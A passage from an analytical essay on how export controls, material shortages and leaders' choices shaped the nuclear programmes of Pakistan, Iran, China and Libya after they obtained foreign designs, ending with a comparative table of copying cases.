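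The supply of tubes probably did not set the pace of Pakistan's program. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, about 1,000 centrifuges were running at Kahuta, Pakistan's enrichment site, in 1984, and serious start-up problems delayed full production. If each centrifuge needed one tube for its casing, Pakistan had bought enough tubes in 1976 for six times as many centrifuges as it was running in 1984. Other parts may have been scarcer, but the delay looks more like the one at the Soviet diffusion plant, where engineers had the equipment and then had to learn to keep it running.

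Pakistan also had outside help, which makes it hard to credit the bomb to the theft alone. China gave Pakistan a bomb design, help with enrichment and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010). Without the Chinese uranium and advice, Pakistan might have taken longer to build a bomb using Khan's stolen designs.

### How controls on parts leak

A government can refuse to license the sale of a complete enrichment plant because such a plant has few possible uses. A steel tube or a valve may have hundreds of uses, and the manufacturer may not know what the customer wants it for. The simplest smuggling method is to place an ordinary order and claim a civilian use. Other methods involve front companies, brokers and shipping through countries with weak controls, according to *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013).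 The report found that smugglers could trick suppliers in any country, including the United States, despite its extensive export laws.

Some countries use "catch-all" clauses, which let officials ban the sale of an unlisted item if they suspect it will go to a weapons programme. These clauses depend on officials acting quickly. In 2001 a Dutch businessman, Slebos, shipped goods to Pakistan that Western officials believed were for centrifuges. According to the arms control website Arms Control Wonk (2006), he was acquitted because the government had not told him promptly that a catch-all clause prohibited the sale.

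Controls in rich countries also do less once poorer countries can supply each other. Khan's network sold Pakistan's surplus equipment and knowledge to other governments. Braun and Chyba, in the journal International Security, call such trade "second-tier proliferation" and argue that it strongly challenges supply controls. Britain's ban on exporting textile machines had a similar weakness after Belgian workshops learned to make them.

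### Iran's nineteen years

After its 1979 revolution, Iran lost nuclear contracts worth about $10 billion with Western companies. In the mid-1980s it asked several countries for help finishing a power station at Bushehr and buying research reactors, without success. Its officials then decided to get enrichment technology on the black market. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations system, reconstructed what followed in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007).

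In 1987 Khan's network offered Iran a dismantled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines, according to IAEA (2006). Iran says it received only drawings and some components of two machines. It also received a fifteen-page document that it says it had not requested. The document covered turning uranium into metal and casting it into hemispheres, a shape used in bomb cores.

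The centrifuge was the P-1, based on an early Urenco design. Western officials told a trade publication that Pakistan had given up on that design by around 1985 in favour of another. Iran was therefore paying for a machine that its supplier was abandoning. The table divides the years before Iran's first working cascade into four periods and gives the main cause of delay in each.

| Period | What Iran did | What mostly held it back |
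|---|---|---|
| 1987–1993 | Three researchers studied the parts and drawings | Few people and little money |
| 1993–1999 | Iran received more parts and tried to make its own | Poor parts, lack of skill, and few staff until 1997 |
| 1999–2003 | Iran bought equipment abroad and began building a plant at Natanz | Purchasing and construction |
| 2003–2006 | Iran suspended enrichment during negotiations | Diplomacy |

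Export controls have little to do with the first period. Iranian officials say that Iran assigned only three people to the work and did not ask the network for help with its technical problems, which suggests the government was in no hurry. The officials had reason to make the early programme look small, but the IAEA cautiously endorsed the figure of three, finding it "not inconsistent" with other evidence.

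The effect of controls in the second period is harder to judge. Between 1994 and 1996 the network delivered more P-1 equipment, most of which Libya had originally ordered. The components were so bad that the suppliers compensated Iran with drawings for a better machine, the P-2, at a meeting in Dubai in 1996. Controls contributed indirectly to Iran getting bad components, since a buyer with access to reputable manufacturers would not have needed Khan's leftover equipment. But Iran also lacked the skill to make the parts itself, and it put few people on the project until 1997.

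The clearest case of controls working is the P-2 centrifuge. Iran did nothing with the drawings until 2002 because, its officials said, it could not yet master the manufacturing. A private contractor then began making a modified version. He found most of the materials in Iran but had to look abroad for a few items, including special magnets. He obtained 150 magnets and tried to order tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled. The lack of magnets held back this better machine, at least for a time. However, the secret programme had also come to light in August 2002, and the Iranian atomic agency ended his contract in March 2003.

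Iran suspended enrichment in November 2003 and restarted it in January 2006. That April it began testing its first complete cascade of 164 machines, which had taken nineteen years to get running. Within nineteen months of that first test, by November 2007, Iran had installed 18 cascades, or 2,952 machines, at its main Natanz plant, according to the IAEA. But the IAEA also found that operators were feeding in less gas than a plant of that design should handle, and it measured enrichment of at most 4.0 percent, while Iran claimed 4.8.

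By 2014 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA. Iran lost some machines to sabotage. The best-known case, the Stuxnet computer worm, came to light in 2010, so it cannot explain the delay before 2006. Iran also built several more productive models of its own, including the IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6, so the cancelled magnets had slowed the move to better machines but had not prevented it.

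### After the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and withdrew its staff at the end of the month. In September 2025 Iran agreed in Cairo to a procedure for resuming inspections, but it declared the agreement void on 20 November, according to an IAEA report published in Persian by the news site Tabnak (2026). *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that a second war began on 28 February 2026 and that attackers again hit nuclear facilities.

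The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 lists what it can no longer verify. Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent and 8,599.6 kilograms at lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Neither figure is current. The 440.9-kilogram figure is an estimate of the stock on 13 June 2025, as Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out. The IAEA concluded that it could not rule out diversion of the material to other uses, but it did not find that Iran had diverted it.

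Enriching natural uranium to 60 percent takes most of the work needed to reach 90 percent, so a state that still has a stock of 60 percent uranium needs far fewer centrifuges to finish. Bombing a plant reduces N in the formula, perhaps to zero, but does not reverse the enrichment of any uranium that survives. Nobody outside Iran can say publicly how much of its stock survived.

The position of the machines is almost as uncertain. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the attacks began, and they have still not seen it and do not know exactly where it is. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that there was no sign Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). That is useful evidence about known sites but much weaker evidence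 about a hidden one. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), but the station runs on Russian fuel, and visiting it would not show whether Iran was making centrifuges elsewhere.

The strikes did not remove what Iran had learned since 1987. If Iran still has enough engineers and workshops, a new programme would start well ahead of where the three researchers began with their box of parts. But damaged factories, sanctions and surveillance could make rebuilding slow.

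### Did the controls matter?

Albright and colleagues argue for controlling supplies. They found that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years "depended importantly on foreign supplies". They expected smuggling to remain the way developing countries get and improve such weapons. They recommended more than 100 measures, including wider export controls and lists of suspicious orders that companies and governments could share.

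Countries that depended on foreign parts would not necessarily have struggled without them, since a government that can buy a part abroad may not bother to learn to make it. Pakistan bought tubes from Tilburg because they were for sale, and nobody knows how long its own workshops would have needed to produce them.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that this kind of dependence is now a choice. He thinks nearly all states can build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. Weapons technology has not changed while ordinary industry has become more skilled, so the barrier to building one disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed the technical directors of many of them. Depending on the count, 13 or 14 countries had succeeded with modest resources or without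 outside help.

Kemp also relied on formerly secret government studies. In one of them, the American contractor Union Carbide concluded that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small hidden plant for a few weapons. But it also concluded that a less developed country would need help from more experienced ones to do so quickly, according to the National Security Archive. This matters because a government may expect export controls to cause only a delay of several years.

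The count of independent programmes has limits too. It includes Italy and Sweden, which had far more industry than Pakistan in 1976 and never built weapons. Building a few working machines in a laboratory is also much easier than building a plant with thousands. Programme directors may understate foreign help because it diminishes their own achievement. Still, Kemp's evidence strongly suggests that a determined, competent government could build a simple centrifuge today.

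Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the hard part is knowing how to run a research programme, and that technical barriers can make weakness in this area worse, as in Libya and possibly Iraq. He also accepts that controls can limit high-performance centrifuges, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In the formula, controls may therefore do more to hold down u than to keep N at zero. This would matter most to a state that wanted a large arsenal, since a state content with a few bombs could make do with a larger number of simple machines.

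Iraq's experience fits Kemp's argument poorly. Iraq began its centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987 and, after a poor start, hired disaffected German engineers. By January 1991 it had tested a modified Urenco machine. Iran bought its first drawings in 1987 too, but did not test its machines successfully until the end of the 1990s. Iraq's institutions may have been weak, but skilled foreigners got it to a machine test in less than four years. This suggests that governments trying to stop a country from using stolen designs should watch for travelling engineers as closely as for shipments of parts.

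The evidence from Pakistan supports Kemp's view that motive mattered more than supply. American pressure closed the French route, and Pakistan continued with another. Perkovich found no single action that would have stopped the program and thinks Pakistan's fear of India made a determined effort almost inevitable. But Pakistan is poor evidence of what controls could have done, because the restrictions on parts came late. Earlier controls might have delayed the program by several years.

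Changing Pakistan's motives was no easier. In 1975 Bhutto told Washington that his nuclear policy depended on getting enough conventional weapons. The following year the Americans offered to sell him 110 attack aircraft if he gave up the French plant, but the offer did not cover the centrifuges Khan was already building. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help and became less willing to punish it. Each year from 1986 to 1989 the president certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device, which allowed American aid to continue. According to Perkovich, Pakistan could already make one in 1987.

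Iran's case is stronger evidence that the controls worked, though not as strong as its nineteen-year delay suggests. The first six years were largely Iran's own choice, and negotiations took up the last two. In the remaining eleven or so, shortages, poor parts and lack of skill all played a role. A reasonable guess is that controls account for a few of those years and kept Iran on an inferior machine for longer. That guess could be too high or too low, because nobody knows how fast Iran would have moved with good parts and the same small staff.

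In 2014, Jenkins used Kemp's argument to ask why negotiators should insist that Iran dismantle centrifuges if controls were only a hurdle. One answer is that fewer centrifuges give other governments more warning. A country with 19,000 centrifuges can make a bomb's worth of uranium much sooner than one with 1,000 of the same kind, even if both know equally well how to build them. Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement limited its enrichment to 3.67 percent. By June 2025, the agreement was defunct and Iran had a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

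## Stolen warhead data and China's small arsenal

China was in a stronger position than Pakistan and Iran, which struggled for years to make machines from designs they already had. It tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and compact warheads between 1992 and 1996. In 1999 a US congressional committee accused it of stealing secrets about seven American warheads. Yet China's arsenal stayed at around 200 warheads until about 2019. Either something prevented China from building more in those two decades, or its leaders did not want more.

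### The Cox Committee's accusations

Congress set up the committee, led by Congressman Christopher Cox, in June 1998 to investigate launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets. That October the investigation expanded to include the nuclear weapons laboratories. The committee's chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* lists seven warheads about which China had obtained classified information. The most advanced was the W-88, which American submarines carry on Trident missiles. In a thermonuclear warhead, a small plutonium bomb, the primary, sets off a second stage that supplies most of the energy. The W-88 fits both stages into a slender cone.

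The committee judged that the thefts had "saved the PRC years of effort and resources", because Chinese designers received information that worked and avoided approaches that would have failed. It did not say how many years. It thought China would find it very difficult to copy the W-88 exactly, but could build small warheads that borrowed from it, using skills its aerospace industry already had.

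Much of the case rested on one document. In 1995 someone approached the CIA outside China with an official Chinese paper, marked secret, that contained design information on the W-88. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the person, though nobody has established why. Even so, its analysts found that the paper contained American warhead information.

The committee also argued that China's 45 nuclear tests were too few for it to have developed advanced warheads alone. The United States had carried out about 1,030, the Soviet Union 715 and France 210. The argument is weak because a latecomer knows from public sources that compact warheads work and need not repeat every American experiment.

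The committee's firmest case concerned laser fusion, not the design of a warhead. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty in 1997 to passing classified information to Chinese scientists during a visit in 1985. He had told them how to use lasers to create tiny fusion explosions, which let scientists study some of the physics of a bomb without testing one.

### What other investigators accepted

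American intelligence agencies had already finished their own damage assessment in April 1999, and a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah had reviewed it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, the agencies agreed that China had used espionage to obtain "at least basic design information" on several modern American weapons, including the W-88. They thought this had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons. They did not know whether China had any blueprints, and they thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own work than to copy American warheads. They could not tell how much China had learned from spies and how much from publications, conferences, leaks and its own research. An official told reporters, "We can't determine how much they got," according to the Los Angeles Times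 (1999).

In the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, Cox Committee member John Spratt gave a narrower list of losses than his colleagues had. He wrote that the only design data known for certain to have been lost concerned the W-88 and the W-70, an older neutron bomb (a warhead that kills mainly by radiation). For four other warheads, China had obtained classified figures such as the ratio of weight to yield, from which a designer can learn what is achievable but not how to achieve it.

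The Carnegie Endowment went further and said that, by the agencies' own judgement, the committee's most dramatic statements were untrue. That is a little too strong, because the agencies agreed that espionage had helped China's weapons programme but declined to say how much.

Scholars at Stanford published a longer critique, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), in December 1999. They found that the committee had given no information tracing any Chinese weapon to an American source, and noted that the 1995 document proved access to secrets only if its contents were not already public. They also caught plain errors, such as the committee's statement that the United States never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three. The critics were not entirely detached, since one worked at the Livermore laboratory and their editor had once directed it. They accepted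 that the evidence might exist in the classified version of the committee's report.

By the end of 1999 it was fairly well established that China had some secret information about the W-88. The claim that China used it in the warheads it tested in the 1990s was an inference from the warheads' small size and the timing.

The stolen data may have been more valuable than a saving of a few years suggests, because China was hurrying to finish its tests before it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. A Chinese designer who fell two years behind in 1994 might never have tested the warhead, rather than just testing it late. Johnston and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that stolen information could produce a new generation of weapons without tests. If the thefts saved even a year or two, they may have determined whether China got a compact warhead it could trust.

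How much the stolen data helped depends on how far Chinese designers would have got without it, and recent research suggests quite far. Hui Zhang, a physicist who trained in Beijing and works at Harvard, used new Chinese-language sources to trace the programme. *Development of China's Nuclear Warhead Miniaturization and Its Strategic Implications* (Zhang, 2025) concludes that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than outsiders had assumed. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, takes his work as proof that most American analysts had underrated China. This finding does not settle how much the spies contributed, because good designers need stolen data less but can also do more with it. Chinese writers also have little reason to credit American secrets.

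### What a smaller warhead allows

In the late 1970s, China's warheads had yields of several megatons and were roughly equivalent to American designs of the 1950s. Only large missiles and aircraft could carry them. A lighter warhead allows either a smaller missile, which fits on a truck or in a submarine where an enemy has trouble finding it, or a longer range for a missile of the same size. The longer range might let a Chinese submarine strike the United States from home waters.

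A large missile can also carry several small warheads, each aimed at a different target, an arrangement known as MIRV. In 1999 China had about twenty missiles that could reach the United States. Each carried one warhead, so together they threatened about twenty targets. Putting five warheads on each would have raised that to about a hundred without adding missiles.

China probably wanted smaller warheads mainly for mobility. The American agencies believed that by the 1980s China feared it could not retaliate after a surprise attack, and that this fear had increased its interest in smaller weapons. A government with that fear needs warheads that can survive an attack, but not necessarily many of them.

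### The plutonium stock

One possible reason for the small arsenal is that China ran out of material for warheads. Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, writes that China made weapons plutonium in two reactors, one of which probably closed in 1984 and the other by November 1986. China stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1987. After subtracting the material used in tests, Zhang estimates that China has about 2.9 ± 0.6 metric tons of weapons plutonium and about 14 ± 3 metric tons of highly enriched uranium.

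Older estimates were mostly lower. In *The History of Plutonium Production in China*, Zhang (2017) compares the new figure with his own 2010 estimate and the US Energy Department's 1999 estimate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Estimates of Chinese Pu and HEU Production* gives another range and suggests assuming four kilograms of plutonium per warhead. The table applies that assumption to all four estimates.

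| Estimate | Plutonium for weapons, in tons | Warheads at 4 kg each |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2010 | 1.1–2.5 | 275–625 |
| US Energy Department, 1999 | 1.7–2.8 | 425–700 |
| Union of Concerned Scientists, after 0.2 tons for tests | 1.8–4.8 | 450–1,200 |
| Zhang, 2017 | 2.3–3.5 | 575–875 |

An arsenal of 200 warheads would have used 0.8 tons of plutonium, less than the low end of any of these ranges. By Zhang's latest central estimate, China had enough plutonium for about 725 warheads, more than three times as many as it had. The estimates are uncertain, particularly for the second reactor. NSI's *China's Historical Plutonium Production*, a review of rival studies, found that Zhang and two Russian researchers differed dramatically about that reactor's output. But plutonium comes close to limiting the size of the arsenal only under the lowest estimate.

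Chinese leaders had also chosen to stop producing plutonium, the material Stalin's bomb had waited for in 1949. At their peak the two reactors could make about 395 kilograms a year, enough for nearly a hundred warheads at four kilograms each. After Deng Xiaoping took charge in the late 1970s, he judged that no large war was likely for twenty years and moved money to the civilian economy. In 1982 the government told the nuclear industry to improve the quality of its products instead of making more. It also abandoned a plutonium complex inside a mountain that workers had begun in 1967, and Deng closed the two reactors.

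### Too few missiles

A shortage of missiles fits the record better. China had material for hundreds more warheads but few missiles to put them on, and new missiles came late. The Cox Committee expected the DF-31, a mobile missile designed for a smaller warhead, to enter service as early as 2002. It first flew in 1999, three years after China's last warhead test. The longer-range DF-31A did not enter service until 2007. The missile was the pacing constraint, in the sense used for the Soviet bomb, so designing the warhead faster would not have brought the weapon into service sooner.

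This explanation does not easily account for the large missiles that China already had. The agencies reported in 1999 that China had been technically able for many years to develop MIRVs for its large silo-based missile, the DF-5, "but has not done so". China may have lacked a light enough warhead before the 1990s tests, but it had one afterwards and still did not put multiple warheads on the DF-5 until about 2015.

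Low spending explains part of the delay. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, writes that under Deng the government did not spend enough to ensure that the DF-5, then its only intercontinental missile, could reach the American mainland. Deng told the armed forces in 1985 to be patient. The government could have relieved some of the missile shortage by spending more.

### A small arsenal by choice

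The American arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis is the best-known defender of the view that China's leaders wanted only a small force. In this view, they believed that a few weapons able to survive an attack and strike back would deter an enemy about as well as hundreds. Johnston and colleagues similarly wrote in 1999 that China had announced no doctrine, but that its leaders' few remarks suggested minimum deterrence, the idea that a small force that can retaliate is enough.

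The neutron bomb is the clearest case of a stolen design that China could have deployed but did not. China took design information on the W-70 in the late 1970s. Chinese weapons scientists began work on a neutron bomb around the same time, although some thought it unnecessary, and combined it with research on smaller warheads, according to the US National Defense University Press (2015). China tested the bomb in 1988. By then the design worked and China had plenty of plutonium, but Zhao writes that Deng and like-minded officials decided not to deploy the bomb because a weapon that was easier to use was better suited to fighting a war than deterring one.

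Zhao nonetheless doubts that China had any special wisdom about small arsenals. He thinks Mao Zedong settled for a few weapons because he could not afford to compete, and saw no point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". In 1969, when Mao feared a Soviet attack, he led the drafting of an order telling the army to prepare for nuclear war. From the 1980s the armed forces raised little objection to Western ideas such as launching missiles before an enemy's warheads arrive, but political leaders held them back, which different leaders might not do.

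China "chose" a small arsenal in two different senses. Under Mao, it had little choice. The nuclear programme reportedly took more than half of all military research spending between 1965 and 1979, and China still could not have matched the superpowers. By the 1990s China could have produced several hundred more warheads, but its government preferred to spend the money on other things. Chinese leaders could have kept the arsenal small in both periods without believing that a small arsenal was best.

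### The expansion since 2020

The recent build-up offers a better test of these explanations than anything written in the 1990s. In March 2020 China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with 320 silos between them. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, put its stockpile at about 620 warheads, and collected earlier American estimates and forecasts:

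| Source | Estimate at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1984 | 150–360 | more than 800 by 1994 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1999 | no figure | more than 460 by 2020 |
| Pentagon, 2020 | low 200s | no figure |
| Pentagon, 2022 | more than 400 | about 1,500 by 2035 |
| Pentagon, 2025 | low 600s | more than 1,000 by 2030 |

Both early forecasts were far too high. In the mid-2000s the Federation of American Scientists, where Kristensen works, had to halve its own figure to about 200 warheads. The Pentagon has omitted its forecast of 1,500 warheads from its reports since 2023, though it still expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

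The current figures agree partly because they depend on each other. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted about 600 Chinese warheads in June 2025, a fifth more than the year before, according to Breaking Defense (2025). But Kristensen also works on SIPRI's estimates, which are based on the same research as the federation's. Kristensen and colleagues could not reproduce the Pentagon's figure from the missiles they could see, and had to assume that China had made up to 160 warheads for the new silos. The Pentagon says that China has loaded more than 100 silos, but satellite photographs have not shown widespread loading.

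If the count is roughly right, a lack of plutonium cannot explain the earlier restraint. China's arsenal tripled between 2019 and 2025, and no public evidence shows that it had produced significant new plutonium for weapons by then. At four kilograms each, 620 warheads need about 2.5 tons, which the old stock could supply if Zhang's latest estimate is right. Most of that stock had been available since the 1980s. The inference would fail if China had secretly made more plutonium, or if its newer warheads use much less than its old ones.

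The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Modernizing from Behind* (2018) argued that the best way to limit China's future arsenal was to stop it producing fissile material and testing new designs. Two years later China started building the silos, and its arsenal tripled, apparently without producing more fissile material or testing new designs. China developed the warhead on its DF-31 missiles through its tests in the 1990s. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a small secret test in June 2020, but the test ban organisation could not identify the cause of two tiny tremors its instruments recorded on the day of the alleged test.

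The expansion also weakens the doctrinal explanation, at least in its simple form. China has tripled its number of warheads while still promising never to use nuclear weapons first and saying that it keeps them at the "minimum level" its security requires. A defender of the explanation can reply that the minimum rises as American missile defences improve, because more warheads must survive for some to get through. According to the Arms Control Association's *Introductory Note From the Damage Assessment Review Panel*, the panel that reviewed the 1999 assessment said concern about such defences was already driving Chinese spying. But a doctrine that fits both 200 warheads and 1,000 does not predict how many China will build.

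Zhao's explanation fits the dates best. He attributes the change largely to Xi Jinping's belief that a stronger arsenal will make the United States treat China with more caution. The extra warheads would have been of little use without missiles, but the missile industry grew when the government paid for it, and its sites expanded by 21 million square feet after early 2020. American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly, and China later covered dozens of silos, apparently to repair them.

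For most of the period after 1996, then, China was able to use its compact warhead design, but its leaders did not need many of the warheads. An outsider in 2010 could easily have mistaken this restraint for inability, because either would have left China with the same 200 warheads. The difference matters to anyone who counts on a shortage to hold a rival back, because a rival that has merely chosen restraint can change its mind within a few years, as China did.

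Plutonium may limit China's arsenal in the next few years. Zhang's estimate of 2.9 tons would be enough for about 725 warheads at four kilograms each. To reach 1,000, China would have to use less than three kilograms per warhead or find more plutonium. Kristensen and colleagues think the existing stock might support about 1,000 warheads in total, but not an additional 1,000 by 2035. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation also expects plutonium to limit the expansion unless China makes more.

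China is building plants that could supply plutonium for warheads. By some estimates, two CFR-600 fast-breeder reactors on the coast of Fujian could yield more than 330 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for about eighty warheads. The first began running at low power in 2023. To extract the plutonium, China has finished one civilian reprocessing plant in Gansu province and is building two more, the last of which should open in the early 2030s.

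China says the reactors are for civilian use, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Is Russia Helping China Expand Its Nuclear Weapons Program* gives some reasons not to assume otherwise. Russia supplies the fuel under an agreement that neither country tried to hide. China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium to the IAEA in 2017, but may have done so because it had become less open in general. The Pentagon, however, believes China intends to use the plants for warheads. The reactors will provide little evidence of China's intent for some time, because any large civilian programme would also separate plutonium.

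The Pentagon noted in 2025 that China's warhead production had slowed. If a shortage of plutonium is the reason, the arsenal should level off between 700 and 1,000 warheads and grow again only once the Gansu plants have been running for a few years. If it passes 1,000 before then, the estimates of China's old plutonium stock are probably too low, or its warheads need less plutonium than outsiders think.

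## When shortages cancelled a stolen design, and when they did not

China had enough plutonium for hundreds more warheads but did not build them for decades. Libya, by contrast, tried for years to make a bomb and never got close, although A.Q. Khan's smuggling network sold it centrifuge drawings, thousands of centrifuge parts and a warhead design. When Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in December 2003, Libya had no working enrichment plant. Libya is the clearest case here of a shortage making a design useless, but much of what it lacked was not something foreign governments could withhold.

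### What Libya lacked

Libya began work on centrifuges in the early 1980s with the help of a foreign expert, who left in 1992 without producing a working one. Khan had offered his own technology in January 1984. According to the IAEA's closing report of 2008, a Libyan official turned him down because the work demanded more people and industry than Libya had. Libya changed its mind in 1989 and received some drawings and parts in January 1991. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo over the bombing of an American airliner, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

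Libya revived the programme in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 complete centrifuges of the older type that Iran had bought, and most of the parts for 200 more. The missing parts included the rotors, the cylinders that spin. By October 2000 Libyan engineers had run a single machine successfully. They then started to build cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had finished none of them by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment to another site for security.

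By then Libya had also ordered 10,000 machines of a more advanced type. Parts began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, again without any rotors. According to an earlier IAEA report, the parts were still in unopened boxes when inspectors examined them in January 2004. Libya had paid for a very large N in the formula for a plant's output, but u and a were still zero.

The centrifuges would also have had little to enrich. Libya had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, but centrifuges need uranium hexafluoride gas. In 1986 Libya bought a modular conversion plant from a Japanese company, but it came without assembly or operating instructions and without the equipment to make the gas. Most of it sat in storage until 1998. Libya then ordered 20 tonnes of the gas from Khan's network and received about two. Two tonnes contain roughly 1.4 tonnes of uranium, of which less than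 ten kilograms is uranium-235. Since no plant recovers all of that, Libya probably did not have enough gas for one bomb.

The shortage of people was worse. Khan's associates trained Libyans in welding, machining and quality control, but by Libya's account nobody gave them practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials, writes in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) that scientists often did not come to work, and that the government could not easily dismiss them because it had so few. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* adds that some of the absent staff had taken second jobs because their salaries were so low. Braut-Hegghammer also writes that staff left some equipment in its packaging for fear that the unsteady electricity supply would break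 it, and that sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet-supplied research reactor.

The warhead design reached Libya in late 2001 or early 2002. American officials who removed the papers found documents in Chinese, according to The Washington Times (2008). Libya said it had not checked whether the design was credible. The IAEA found this surprising, given how much Libya was spending on enrichment, but accepted the claim after visiting the country's institutes and workshops. It also concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components of a weapon.

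### How far Libya was from a bomb

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, visited four sites in December 2003 and said the programme was "all in boxes", in an interview published by the Acronym Institute. But American and British visitors had seen centrifuges that seemed to be in working order, and one Western official called it a serious programme, according to the Washington Institute.

The two descriptions are largely compatible, because the visitors were describing what Libya owned, while ElBaradei was describing what Libya was able to do. Each side also had some reason for its emphasis. Washington and London wanted a success after finding no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the IAEA had to admit that it had not known about Libya's enrichment programme.

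American intelligence had also made the mistake of judging Libya by its purchases. In 1999 it estimated that Libya might have a bomb by 2015. Two years later, after learning about the deals with Khan, it changed the date to 2007. *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential commission on intelligence, calls this a basic analytical error, because a state that can buy parts may not be able to make them work. The commission thought many analysts knew too little about the industry and scientific training a weapons programme requires.

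Later estimates also differ. In her paper for *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013), Braut-Hegghammer cites inspectors who thought Libya was three or four years from starting its enrichment plant, and adds that it would have had to find the staff in that time. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the head of the programme told her Libya had been five years from a weapon, a claim she calls clearly unrealistic in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. She believes the programme was a series of initiatives that collapsed one after another.

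Gaddafi had reasons besides the shortages to end the programme. He wanted relief from sanctions and better relations with the West, and his government had offered to discuss its weapons programmes as early as 1992. The commission says only that slow progress may have been one of his reasons. But if Libya had been running thousands of centrifuges by 2003, Gaddafi would have had much more to give up and might have demanded far more in return.

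### The cases compared

The table counts years from the date engineers could start working from the foreign design. "Useful numbers" means enough to serve the copier's main purpose, which is a matter of judgement.

| Case | What the copier obtained | Scarce input | Did outsiders control it? | Years to first unit | Years to useful numbers | What ended the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Description of the American bomb, 1945 | Uranium, then plutonium | Partly: most of the known ore | 4 | 8 (about 100 charges) | New mines and more reactors |
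| Tu-4 bomber | Three B-29s, copied from 1945 | Parts from supplier industries | Only a few, such as tyres | 2 | 4 (whole regiments) | Retooled factories |
| American cotton mills | Arkwright's system, in Slater's memory, 1789 | Skilled mechanics, then capital | Britain tried, with little success | 1 | 20 (31,000 spindles) | Trained workers, then high prices under the embargo |
| Soviet-bloc mainframes | IBM's architecture and software, from 1967 | Good chips and the machines to make them | Largely | 5 | About 10, mostly of an outdated design | Nothing before the Soviet Union broke up |
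| Pakistan's centrifuges | Drawings, suppliers' names and Khan's experience, about 1976 | Parts, then operating skill | Partly, and late | 2 (first enriched uranium) | 11 (enough for a rudimentary weapon) | Purchases in Europe, practice and Chinese help |
| Iran's centrifuges | Drawings and parts, 1987 | Good parts and skilled staff | Partly | 19 (first full cascade) | 20 (2,952 machines) | Purchases abroad and a larger staff |
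| China's compact warheads | Data on American warheads, by 1995 | Missiles | No | Unknown; tested by 1996 | About 25 after the tests | Government spending |
| Libya's centrifuges | Drawings and parts, 1991; warhead design, about 2002 | Trained staff and rotors | Rotors yes, staff no | 9 for one machine; no cascade | Never | Nothing; Libya gave up in 2003 |

The time it takes to build a first working unit is a poor guide to how long it will take to build a useful number of them. Slater had a mill running in about a year, but the industry needed nearly two more decades to grow. Iran took nineteen years to get its first cascade working, then installed 2,952 centrifuges in nineteen months.

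Foreign control of the scarce input also explains less than one might expect about when shortages cancelled a stolen design. Outsiders largely controlled the input throughout only in the Soviet-bloc computer case, where the shortage lasted to the end. The bloc still built nearly 17,000 mainframes. Libya built nothing, mainly because it lacked trained people of its own.

### Why some shortages lasted

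A shortage should last longer if only a few suppliers can provide the scarce item. The Western embargo on chip-making equipment for the Soviet Union worked fairly well for this reason, although Soviet buyers smuggled in thousands of pieces. Iran's work on its more advanced centrifuge stalled when suppliers cancelled an order for magnets.

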